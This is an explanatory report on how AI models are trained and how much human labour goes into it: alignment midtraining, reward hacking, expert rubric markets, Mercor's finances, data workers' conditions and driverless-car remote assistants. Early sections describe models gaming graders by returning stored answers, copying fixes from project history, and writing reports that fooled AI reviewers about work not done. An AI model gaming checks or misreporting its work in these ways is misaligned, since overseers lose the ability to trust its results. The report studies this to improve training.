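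Related studies disagree on how far the effect extends. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical later training can adopt different values depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of such documents tended to disappear after reasoning training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. Anthropic had found that the benefit survived reinforcement learning, but its test used environments meant to make the model less harmful, which would tend to preserve the benefit. The OpenAI and Anthropic studies also used different documents and models.

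In December, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which come from a limited set of tests, but it makes those results weak evidence of good behaviour in untested situations.

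### Models that exploit the grader

A model in training learns whatever scores well, including ways to fool the grader. DeepSeek avoided reward models when training R1 to reason because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs. It used preference scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that this was possible only because the earlier stages had already made the model's reasoning robust.

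Programs can be fooled as well. In the median example, an attempt could recognise the test lists and return stored answers, and it would earn the same reward as an honest solution. The danger is greatest on problems that the model cannot yet solve. If 15 of 16 attempts fail honestly and one cheats successfully, the cheat gets an advantage of

$$\frac{1 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx 3.9$$

which is the largest possible in a group of 16. Hard problems are the ones a strong model needs, so the graders for them need the most care. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their documents and advice to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training environments reward cheating.

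Using another model to look for cheating helps only up to a point. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents in ordinary use whose write-ups convinced AI reviewers that the agents had achieved something they had not, occasionally even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact form of cheating. Training agents on such a reviewer's scores would teach them to write more persuasive reports.

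### Loss of variety

A model that learns from its own output can also lose what it rarely produces. Suppose a phrase appears in 1% of a model's texts, and the next model trains on a sample of 100 of them. The chance that the sample doesn't contain the phrase is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If it doesn't, the next model is unlikely to use the phrase, and later samples are even less likely to include it. Researchers call the result of many such rounds model collapse. Real training sets are far larger, but they also contain many things much rarer than one in a hundred.

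A verifier can remove wrong answers from generated data, but it cannot add what the model no longer produces. Tencent's team noticed that documents written by a model were shorter and more alike than real ones and sometimes contained placeholders, which gave agents shortcuts they would not have in real work. The team therefore used real files where it could find them and kept a list of skills to see which ones the generated tasks did not cover enough.

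Absolute Zero improved by learning from its own output because the code runner gave it new information about what each program actually does. A model that marks its own essays gets no such outside correction.

### Human data per unit of ability

Much paid work is like an essay, which is harder to score than a program. Epoch AI found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where work is easier to score, but easy scoring may not be enough to speed up progress. Epoch AI found no speed-up on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that a program can score but where a model gets only five attempts and no outside tools. It suggests that companies have not focused their training on such problems, though it has too little early data to be sure. For work without a right answer, experts can write rubrics for a model to apply, but someone has to check whether a better score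 means more useful work. In METR's test of AI-designed evaluations, better scores did not mean more useful work.

The experiments show that models can now reach a given level of ability with less human data, at least where something other than a person can check the result. *EnvLunch* tests this most directly, by measuring performance with different numbers of human-annotated tasks. Agents that first practised on tasks from the databases started out better and so needed fewer annotated tasks. None of the experiments eliminated human input entirely, since even Absolute Zero started from a model trained on human text.

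These experiments don't show whether the total amount of training labour is falling, because each one measures how little human data a model needs to reach a fixed goal, while companies keep changing the goal. Once a model reliably solves every problem in a collection, all its attempts score the same as the group average, so it learns nothing more from them. The company then has to find harder problems or a new kind of work. If no program can check that work, the company will need people to check it.

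## Market records of what AI companies buy from human experts

When no program can check a kind of work, an AI company can pay experts to write criteria for good work, then use those criteria to grade thousands of attempts. Companies also buy simulated workplaces for their models to practise in. Their spending gives a rough idea of how much labour goes into training frontier models, though most of the figures come from the sellers.

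### From an expert's hour to a training score

The expert writes a realistic task, preferably one that current models get wrong, along with an ideal answer and a rubric. Other experts review all three, looking for unclear instructions, missing information and criteria that two people might read differently. The model being trained then attempts the task many times, and a grading model checks each attempt against each criterion. Training makes the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored above average.

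Suppose a lawyer writes a task in which the model has to read a supply contract and advise a shop owner whether to sign it. The rubric and two of the model's answers might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points out that the contract renews automatically | +5 | Yes | No |
| Works out the cancellation fee correctly | +4 | No | Yes |
| Suggests new wording for the worst clause | +3 | Yes | Yes |
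| Uses language a shop owner would understand | +1 | No | Yes |
| Mentions a clause that isn't in the contract | −5 | No | Yes |

An answer's score is its total divided by the 13 points available:

$$A = \frac{5+3}{13} \approx 0.62 \qquad B = \frac{4+3+1-5}{13} \approx 0.23$$

If the model's attempts average 0.40, training makes answers like A more likely and answers like B less likely. Without the last criterion, both answers would score 8 out of 13, so training would not favour either. A second lawyer might give the fee 10 points and deduct only 2 for the invented clause. A would then score 0.42 and B 0.63, so training would favour B.

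One rubric can grade any number of attempts. Suppose the lawyer and the reviewers spend ten hours on the task, and the company uses it in five training runs with 64 attempts in each. The grading model then makes 1,600 judgements (320 attempts, each graded on five criteria), or 160 per hour of expert work. But these judgements all concern one contract, so a company that wants its model to handle many kinds of legal work still needs many tasks.

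### What a training environment contains

A task like the lawyer's needs only a document and a rubric, but an agent learning to use office software also needs an environment to practise in. Barber and Denain describe the trade in these environments in an Epoch AI newsletter from early 2026, drawing on interviews and written answers from 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build the environments.

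An environment consists of the actions a model can take, such as clicking buttons or running code, and the files and simulated software those actions affect. Each task adds an instruction and a grader. In a copy of a spreadsheet program, for instance, the model might have to summarise revenue by region, and the grader would compare the result with a reference solution. One simulated application can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one task.

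Specialist start-ups build many of these environments. Older data companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly labelled data, now also sell environments. One founder said the older companies' main advantage is "they have the guys", meaning they can staff a large project faster than an AI company could hire. AI companies also build environments themselves, which keeps their training plans secret and saves them the supplier's margin. Software makers sometimes help simulate their own products.

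Environments need repeated repair because models find ways to score well without doing the task. If the task is to fix a bug, for example, the project's stored history may include a later version in which programmers fixed it, and a model can copy that fix. The builders then have to remove the history and run the model again to check for other shortcuts. One founder said this takes "many many iterations". Interviewees called resistance to such cheating the most important mark of an environment's quality, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year.

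The difficulty also has to suit the model. Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. If it solves a task 2% of the time and makes 64 attempts, the chance of at least one success to learn from is

$$1 - 0.98^{64} \approx 73\%$$

At a success rate of 0.5%, the chance falls to 27%. If every attempt fails, the task may be impossible, so another person has to try it without seeing the solution. A developer might discard a task as too easy once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

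Most of these jobs are hard to crowdsource. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" but managing them and controlling quality is. A researcher worried about contractors who secretly use a language model to write their tasks. The interviewees may exaggerate these difficulties, since several of them sell a solution, but buyers would have little reason to complain about quality if cheap tasks worked just as well.

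### What tasks and environments cost

Several interviewees put the usual price of a task at \$200 to \$2,000, though a few complex software tasks cost \$20,000. A copy of a website costs around \$20,000 according to SemiAnalysis, while one interviewee mentioned about \$300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Spread over 300 tasks, a \$20,000 copy adds about \$67 per task and a \$300,000 copy adds \$1,000. Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter.

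A buyer who wants exclusive use of a task pays four or five times as much, which suggests that sellers otherwise expect to sell it to about that many customers. Adding up what all AI companies spend can therefore overstate the labour involved. If five companies each pay \$500 for the same task, they spend \$2,500 in total, but people did the work only once.

The largest reported budget is Anthropic's. In September 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that the company had discussed spending more than \$1 billion on environments over the following year. At \$2,000 per task, \$1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. The report covers only discussions, so it does not establish what Anthropic eventually spent.

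### Mercor's contractors and revenue

Mercor is the seller with the most detailed public figures. It has 30,000 contractors and says it pays them more than \$4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. That averages about \$133 per contractor per day and would total about \$1.5 billion over a year.

Mercor's reported average pay of \$85 an hour makes it possible to estimate the hours:

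$$\frac{\$4{,}000{,}000}{\$85} \approx 47{,}000 \text{ hours a day}$$

This comes to about 17 million hours a year, the equivalent of 8,600 full-time jobs. Each contractor would average about an hour and a half a day, so most either do this work part-time or are not active every day. In under four days, they would work the 167,000 hours that Fei-Fei Li's team once estimated for checking ImageNet's pictures by hand. The pay figure is an average that Mercor reported in late 2025, so the true number of hours could easily be a third higher or lower. Any unpaid work would add to the total.

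The daily payments can be checked against a leaked financial document. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises The Information's account of it. Mercor had revenue of \$614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models. It paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly \$410 million in six months and \$2.3 million a day. By June, however, revenue was running at \$2 billion a year, which implies contractor payments of about \$3.7 million a day. A little more growth over the summer would raise that to \$4 million. The daily rate is therefore plausible, but \$1.5 billion is a projection from a busy period and far more than contractors had received over the preceding year.

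The document reportedly shows that revenue in the half-year was 70% higher than a year earlier and also higher than in the whole of 2025. Both can be true only if Mercor's revenue fell in the second half of 2025, which is hard to believe. The 70% may instead be a comparison with the preceding six months.

If contractors receive two thirds of the price elsewhere too, and earn \$85 an hour, a \$200 task pays for about an hour and a half of one person's work, a \$2,000 task for about 16 hours, and a \$20,000 task for about four weeks.

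In November Mercor raised \$750 million from investors who valued it at \$20 billion. In the announcement, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, chief executive Foody (2026) wrote that Mercor's network has more than five million experts "getting paid to train frontier AI models". If the number of active contractors was still near the summer's 30,000, fewer than one in a hundred of those experts were working at a given time, so the network is better understood as a list of people Mercor could call on.

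The valuation reflects what investors expect, and some of Mercor's business is fragile because it depends on a handful of large customers. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor had already lost one of them, Meta, because of a data breach. Deeptune, which Mercor bought in July, had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Mercor's chief executive had earlier invested in Deeptune, so the purchase is weak evidence of how much an independent buyer would value such environments.

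### Spending on people and on computing

AI companies spend much more on computing than on human data. Anthropic set out its finances in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts the company's computing costs at \$8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most of that going to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. This spending is growing quickly. Anthropic spent \$5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter alone, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), and nearly \$10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You).

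| Spending | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All AI developers' payments to Mercor | about \$560 million | First half of 2026 |
| Environments, as Anthropic reportedly discussed | over \$1 billion | One year from September 2025 |
| Anthropic's computing | \$8.9 billion | First half of 2026 |
| Anthropic's research and development, including computing | \$9.74 billion | First half of 2026 |

In those six months, Anthropic spent about 16 times as much on computing as all AI developers together paid Mercor. Its computing costs for the first nine months of 2026 were nearly \$19 billion, so \$1 billion for environments would have been about a twentieth of that.

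R&D World's total for Anthropic's research and development also limits what the company can have spent on human data, assuming that it counts human data as research. More than half of the \$8.9 billion for computing went on research, which leaves less than \$5.3 billion of the research budget for everything else, including the pay of Anthropic's own researchers. This limit is too high to be much use for estimating the actual sum, but it does mean that Anthropic spends less on human data than on computing.

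TechSpot reports that OpenAI spent \$19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, up from \$7.81 billion in 2024, and that \$10.59 billion of the 2025 figure went to Microsoft, which supplies it with computing. The remaining \$8.59 billion covered staff, other suppliers and human data.

These ratios compare costs, and a cheap input can still be necessary. Anthropic could not replace a missing grader by renting more chips. Even a large cut to the expert data budget would barely change a company's total spending, which suggests that saving money is a weak reason to replace experts. A company would have a stronger reason if models could produce better tasks, or produce them faster.

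### Why costly computing might favour expert labour

Mechanize, a company that sells training tasks, argued in August 2025 that expensive computing makes cheap tasks a waste of money. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* ("RL" is reinforcement learning), start with the cost of using a task. They expected an attempt soon to take about 500,000 tokens, and they priced tokens at \$15 per million, the rate xAI charged customers for its Grok 4 model. With 64 attempts, one training run costs

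$$500{,}000 \times 64 \times \frac{\$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480$$

per task. If the company uses the task five times, the computing comes to \$2,400. It would then make little sense, they argue, to save money by buying a \$100 task that teaches the model hardly anything. They predicted that within about a year AI companies would pay a few thousand dollars per task for their main models. They also expected companies to turn away from program-generated tasks and crowds of low-paid contractors, and towards full-time specialists who spend months on the work.

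If a better task raises the useful share of its computing by $g$, and the computing costs $C$, the saving is $g \times C$. Spending \$600 more on a task with \$2,400 of computing therefore pays for itself if it makes another quarter of that computing useful. With \$24,000 of computing, another 2.5% is enough. With \$480, the extra \$600 could never pay for itself in saved computing, although it might still be worthwhile if it produced a better model. The case for careful work gets stronger as runs become more expensive, but this is no reason for companies to spend about as much on a task as on its computing.

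The \$2,400 figure also depends on valuing computing at the price customers pay. Anthropic had revenue of \$11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026. If less than a third of its \$5.6 billion of computing that quarter went on serving customers, as in the half-year overall, customers paid more than six times the cost of the computing they used. If the ratio is similar at other companies, the computing for a task would cost them under \$400. Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because a company could have sold the same computing instead. This is reasonable when computing is scarce, and Anthropic's prospectus lists failing to secure enough of it as a significant risk. But a company with idle chips gives up much less by training on a poor task.

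By early 2026, prices had risen only part of the way from \$100 to the few thousand dollars that Mechanize expected by that summer. Barber and Denain heard of prices from \$200 to \$2,000. Mercor's business also looks quite unlike the one Mechanize predicted. It relies on many contractors who average perhaps an hour and a half of work a day, and its revenue was growing fast. The contractors' pay does fit the prediction that companies would move away from crowds of low-paid workers.

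Foody goes further than Mechanize, writing that demand for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* supports the idea that much remains to be done. It compares 29 AI benchmarks with a standard list of 923 American occupations and finds that only 208 have a task with at least five benchmark questions. Those 208 include 29 of the 36 occupations in computing and mathematics, but only 12 of the 89 for doctors, nurses and other healthcare practitioners.

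The map probably exaggerates the gap. It includes only public benchmarks that the best models have not yet mastered, so it omits the private tasks that AI companies train on and the work for which models have already mastered the public benchmarks. It also treats each occupation as needing separate work from experts, but a model that learns to read contracts for lawyers may also become better at reading them for buyers and insurers.

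As models improve, fewer people can write tasks that the models fail, so those people may be able to charge more per hour, but the total number of hours could fall. If pay doubled to \$170 an hour while the hours halved, Mercor would still pay out \$4 million a day. Demand may already be declining in mathematics. An interviewee told Barber and Denain that the field "might be shrinking" as a source of environments, and a founder explained that mathematical tasks are easy to create but improve other skills less.

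### Tasks that models build themselves

Mechanize's argument is about the quality of tasks, and it favours expert labour only if people remain the best source of that quality. If an agent could design a realistic workplace, write a sound grader and find the grader's loopholes, expensive computing would be a reason to buy more of the agent's work. Published experiments have already automated parts of this process, including writing coding puzzles and building office tasks, but they have also produced many impossible tasks. One researcher described similar trouble in the trade, telling Barber and Denain that "everyone" used AI to write copies of websites that were too buggy to be useful.

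Companies that sell expert data already use both people and models to do the work. Foody reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, so some of the money customers pay for "human intelligence" goes on computing. This doesn't mean that Mercor spends more on AI than on people, because the salary figure excludes contractor pay, which is much larger than salaries or profits are likely to be.

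Rising revenue does not reliably indicate rising human hours. Mercor expects to keep 56% of its revenue after direct costs in 2030, up from 33% in the second quarter of 2026. If contractor pay still makes up nearly all of those costs, contractors' share of revenue will fall from about 67% to 44%. If revenue doubled by then, payments to contractors would grow by only about a third. Mercor might reach the higher margin by automating more of the work, charging more for the same work, or selling the same environments to several customers.

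Falling revenue would be equally hard to interpret. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies were doing substantially more of this work in-house. An expert who leaves a Mercor contract for a job at Anthropic drops out of Mercor's figures but does the same training labour. Mercor is also looking for other customers, and expects AI developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese developers as clients.

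So far, spending at Mercor has grown about as fast as spending on computing. If Mercor's revenue rises steadily from the June rate to the \$2.8 billion a year that it forecasts for December, it will take in about \$1.8 billion in 2026, around three times as much as in 2025. By You's estimate, spending on computing grows fourfold each year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Spending on experts would probably lag much further behind if models were already replacing experts as the main authors of training tasks. But Mercor may be taking business from competitors such as Scale AI and Surge, so its growth may overstate that of the whole market.

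Prices would be better evidence than revenue, but no one publishes them regularly. If Mechanize is right, AI companies should pay more for each task and use more hours of skilled work to make it as computing per task rises. If models are taking over the work, each new task should need fewer expert hours, even if total spending keeps rising because companies train on many more tasks. A supplier could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how many tasks it delivered each year and how many hours people spent writing, testing and repairing them.

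## Interviews and surveys of the people who make training data

No supplier publishes how many hours people spend on each training task, so the workers are the best source on what the work involves. Their accounts also show that only the best-paid workers earn the \$85 an hour that Mercor reports as the average for its contractors.

### From \$4 a day to \$1,000 an hour

The best-paid data workers are professionals such as lawyers, doctors and scientists. Malone (2026) reports in *AI companies are paying white-collar experts to train LLMs* that platforms were offering them \$100 an hour or more in November. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter for gig workers, gave a range of \$45 to \$250 in April. A few people earn far more, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

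General raters in rich countries compare search results, check facts in chatbots' answers and describe video clips. Many in the United States earn around \$15 an hour. *Breaking Even This Week* reports that this work is shrinking as companies automate it or move it to cheaper countries.

Annotators in lower-income countries label text, images and speech, and some also moderate social media. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most find tasks on international platforms such as Appen and Clickworker, where they work as independent contractors. Companies seldom reveal what annotators earn, but *GENDIS* (2026), a research dataset of YouTube comments about gender, reports that its annotators were paid about \$4.40 a day in India, \$8.60 in Nigeria and \$10.47 to \$13.92 in Kenya. For an eight-hour day, that is between 55 cents and \$1.74 an hour. These annotators worked for researchers,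 not an AI company, but the Social Science Research Council gives a similar figure of less than \$2 an hour for annotators in Asia, Latin America and Africa.

These pay differences affect how many hours of work a given sum buys. A million dollars in pay buys about 12,000 hours at \$85 an hour, 67,000 at \$15 and 670,000 at \$1.50. Low-paid annotation could therefore be a small part of what an AI company spends on data and still account for most of the hours.

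Education explains less of the pay gap than one might expect. The *GENDIS* annotators in India and Kenya all had a degree or were studying for one. WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a survey of more than 5,000 platform workers in Europe, many of them highly educated people on the margins of the job market, such as migrants and carers.

### Professionals on call

Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers, most of whom asked for pseudonyms, for *You Could Be Next*, which The Verge and New York Magazine published in March 2026. The article begins with Katya, a writer who had moved into content marketing and found that AI had automated much of the work. An AI called Melvin interviewed her, and Mercor then hired her to write prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. Each task took several hours, the pay was good and she enjoyed it. Mercor paused the project two days after she started and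 cancelled it a few days later.

Other people Dzieza interviewed write "reasoning traces", in which they explain every step towards an answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. Some write "stumpers", requests that the model will get wrong. In what Mercor calls world-building, a team of, say, bankers or lawyers plays the staff of an imaginary company and writes a hundred or more documents, such as meeting notes and financial forecasts. One worker described doing this for several 16-hour days. Another team then uses the documents to devise tasks in the simulated office that a model will fail.

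The work stops and starts because of how AI companies buy data. A developer finds that its model is weak at chemistry and pays a supplier to find chemists. The chemists produce a batch of tasks, then wait while the developer sees how it affects the model. If the developer then wants a harder kind of task, the supplier's cost estimate is wrong, so it cuts pay or allows less time. If the developer wants only organic chemists, the others lose their work.

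Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said demands rose while pay and time limits fell. Katya's third project was almost the same as her first, but she also had to stump the model in the same amount of time, for \$8 an hour less. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project for Meta on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for \$21 an hour. It then invited them to a new project, which turned out to be the same job at \$16 an hour. Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers* also reported the cut.

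Software called Insightful recorded what Mercor's contractors did on their computers, and Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. Chris, a contractor who used to work in reality television, switched the software off while he read instructions. He also switched it off when he passed the target time for a task, and kept working for free. Mercor's records would therefore show fewer hours than such tasks took.

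Managers referred to the customer only as "the client". Workers who learned the customer's identity could not tell anyone, even colleagues. As a result, many can describe a task in detail but don't know which model was trained on the results.

One linguist had been submitting three or four rubrics a week, but in late 2025 the models began to find the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. Soon he struggled to submit even one a week. If he was working the same hours, each rubric now took three or four times as long. Then the project ended, and five months later he still had no work. On this project, better models first increased the human time per task, as Mechanize predicted, and then removed the demand for experts like him.

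### The survey by an American union

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025) mostly describes general raters. For the report, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), a union that represents some of them, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 American data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through worker networks. Respondents worked for 28 suppliers, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

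The median respondent earned \$15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or about \$22,600 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 22% had experienced homelessness because they could not afford housing. Many also spent time on the job without pay:

| Experience | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Have to be on call when there are no tasks | 85% |
| Spend at least three hours a week waiting for tasks | 66% |
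| Spend more than eight hours a week waiting | 26% |
| Receive pay for time when there are no tasks | 30% |
| Receive no pay for tests to qualify for work | 53% |
| Receive no pay for training | 26% |

Someone with 29 paid hours at \$15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting really earns

$$\frac{29 \times \$15}{29 + 8} \approx \$11.76$$

an hour. Waiting adds nothing to a model, but unpaid training and unrecorded work do contribute to it, and an estimate of hours based on payments misses both.

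The 160 people surveyed were not a random sample, and people with grievances may have been more likely to answer a union's survey. Even a random sample of that size would be accurate only to within about eight percentage points. The report also gives the share of independent contractors as 23% in one place and 19% in another, so small differences between its figures mean little.

### Short contracts in Africa

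*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) surveyed 81 data workers, 67 of whom were unemployed at the time. Seven, or 11% of those who answered the question, had worked without a contract. Workers at Sama, an outsourcing company, accounted for 14 of the 15 contracts of less than three months and 18 of the 20 contracts with three or more renewals. Of the 24 Sama workers whose contracts specified six to eight hours a day, 11 said they had worked more than eight.

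*Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), which the Aapti Institute wrote for the German development agency GIZ, describes similar insecurity in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. It reports that many workers have no written terms, that software tracks their keystrokes and errors, and that confidentiality agreements often keep moderators from reporting harm to their mental health. It draws on consultations and earlier research, so it shows that these problems exist in several regions but not how common they are.

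Former workers may feel freer to talk, but they may also judge a job more harshly after losing it. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) avoids this problem by using European data-protection law to obtain the moderators' employment contracts. A contract is good evidence of the agreed pay, hours and length of employment, but not of the hours someone actually worked.

### Replies from companies, and people who like the work

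Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can "extend, pause, or end at any time" as clients' needs change. She said many of the complaints came from people who expected it to be like a full-time job. According to AI Productivity, Mercor justified the lower-paid successor to the Meta project by promising "steadier task volumes" and a higher limit on weekly hours. Someone working 30 hours a week at \$21 an hour would need to work more than 39 hours at \$16 to earn as much.

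Companies say they need monitoring software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI to do the work. A senior employee of one data company told Dzieza that AI developers do not inform suppliers about upcoming work, so the suppliers cannot warn their contractors.

Some people benefit from this work. Dzieza interviewed a playwright who was making \$10,000 a month. Respondents to the CWA survey valued working from home and choosing their hours, and many wanted to stay if pay and conditions improved. About a third had a disability, and some interviewees said they or their colleagues could not manage a conventional job. The professionals on Mercor's projects had less control over their time, because tasks could arrive in the evening with half an hour's notice and went to whoever was quickest.

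### Employees or contractors

Companies do not owe independent contractors a minimum wage, overtime or paid breaks. Dzieza reports that by March 2026, three class-action lawsuits in six months had accused Mercor of misclassifying employees as contractors. Surge AI and Scale AI faced similar suits, and Scale was settling. Breaking Even This Week counted five lawsuits against Mercor in April, though these may include other kinds of claim.

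The plaintiffs say that the companies exert "extraordinary control" over a new kind of work that people can do only on the companies' platforms. Both points matter in California, where the law generally presumes that a worker is an employee. To rebut that presumption, a company must show, among other things, that the worker is free from its control and has an independent business of the same kind. In the companies' favour, workers can turn down projects, and many sign up with several suppliers.

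The \$16 rate on Mercor's project was below California's minimum wage. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in states with a minimum above the project's rate, but that people already on the project could continue. If a court decided that these workers were employees, Mercor could owe them the difference. A settlement would leave open whether other workers are employees.

Workers have also won better pay and conditions through collective action. CWA reports that Google's search raters, some of whom had earned as little as \$10 an hour, won a raise to \$14 in 2023. A year later, contractors at Accenture who work on Google's help pages negotiated 30 days' notice of layoffs and a ban on software that monitors keystrokes.

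### How conditions affect the data

Of the CWA respondents, 69% had target times for their tasks, and more than half of them said the times were often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker said they had five minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video was three hours long.

Hurrying people can waste more time than it saves. Suppose a rater with ten minutes picks the better answer 84% of the time, and a rater with five minutes does so 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote of three hurried raters is right with probability

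$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 \approx 78\%$$

In an example with invented accuracy rates, it takes five hurried raters, working 25 minutes in total, to match the accuracy of one rater who had ten minutes. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, concludes that selecting workers on speed and pay lowers quality, and that volunteers are often more accurate than paid workers on specialised data.

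Extra raters help less when unclear instructions mislead all of them in the same way. Only 14% of CWA's respondents found the standards for keeping their job completely clear, and 46% said that at least several times a week they received tasks they lacked the training for. One fact-checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of the bad or unusable work. In late 2024, Google began encouraging raters who received answers outside their field to grade the parts they understood, instead of passing the answers to someone who knew the subject.

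Time pressure also tempts people to use AI. A retail expert told Dzieza that the time allowed for each stumper had fallen from eight hours to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a prompt they could not answer, then had another chatbot make it sound human. Suppliers forbid this, but managers sometimes encourage something similar. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at GlobalLogic, said managers told raters working on Google's models to ask Gemini when they did not know something, instead of researching it. Raters who use Gemini to check its own answers will tend to approve its mistakes. There are no figures for how commonly workers use AI this way, and those who break the rules have good reason to hide it.

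None of this evidence links a particular model's mistake to a hurried or confused worker. Suppliers have other people review the tasks, and AI companies can reject a batch that does not help. InstructGPT improved greatly even though its contractors disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons. Poor working conditions may therefore waste labour more often than they harm the finished model. That waste would increase the human hours behind each useful training example.

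### Why the workforce is hard to count

Estimates of the number of data workers can differ a hundredfold, depending on whether they count everyone who has signed up or only people working in a given week, and whether they cover all AI or only frontier models. CWA estimates that the companies behind the main AI models probably rely on tens of thousands of data workers, while GIZ writes of millions for AI systems in general. Scale AI alone says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees. In March 2026, DoorDash started an AI training programme for its eight million couriers.

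Surveys cannot determine the number, because nobody has a complete list of data workers from which to draw a random sample. The European survey went out as a task on work platforms, so it reached people who were still active, whereas most of the African respondents had lost their jobs. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) surveyed data workers with questions only in English, which excluded annotators who do not read it.

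Testimony also cannot show how much these workers contributed to a particular model. One Mercor agreement lets them describe their job only in phrases like "providing expertise in XYZ domain to improve models for a top AI lab". The AI companies could disclose more, and sometimes have. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) notes that Anthropic's 2022 paper on its early assistant described how the company recruited raters and gave their age, race and education. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic gave only a general statement about outside platforms, much as it did for Opus 5.

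## Disclosures about staff who assist AI systems in service

Companies also seldom say how many people work to keep a service running. Driverless taxis are the best-documented case, because American legislators and regulators asked for details through much of 2026.

### What a remote assistant can do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven developers of self-driving vehicles about the staff who assist the vehicles remotely. One was Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer told a Senate hearing the next day that some of its assistants were in the Philippines.

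According to Waymo's letter of reply, a car in an ambiguous situation sends a request to a pool of agents. An agent trained for that kind of request answers with information or a suggested path, then returns to the pool. The exchange usually takes seconds. The software keeps driving throughout and can reject the suggestion. The simplest requests are to check whether a car is empty or clean. A senior team in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing. Its members can also move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, though Waymo said nobody had done so outside training.

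Tesla gives its remote staff more control, allowing them to drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, lets its remote staff only give advice. It says that if a lorry's request goes unanswered, the lorry will do something safe, such as pulling off the freeway.

Advice can still do harm. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after an agent gave the car wrong information. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it shows that the software can follow bad advice.

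### How many assistants serve how many cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and half in two cities in the Philippines. Human Progress notes that Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule.

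Waymo's cars made more than 400,000 trips a week, so the agents' paid time comes to at most

$$\frac{70 \times 168 \text{ hours} \times 60}{400{,}000} \approx 1.8 \text{ minutes per trip}$$

This includes what agents spend waiting for requests, so the help itself takes less time. An ordinary taxi needs a driver for the whole trip and for the drive to the next passenger.

The number of agents does not show how often the cars request help. If agents are busy 30% of the time and each request takes 20 seconds, the fleet gets help about once every six miles, compared with about once every 57 miles if agents are busy 10% of the time and each request takes a minute. Human Progress argues that 70 agents could not cover 3,000 vehicles unless the software handled the vast majority of situations alone. That is true of driving time, but it would be true at either request rate.

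Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen and that the software resolves the vast majority of them before an agent answers. Waymo withheld the rate as a trade secret, and Markey's office reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their staff step in. May Mobility, another of the seven, argued that such figures could mislead because companies do not measure them in a standard way. That is a fair objection to comparing companies, but one company's figures over several years would still show whether its cars need less help.

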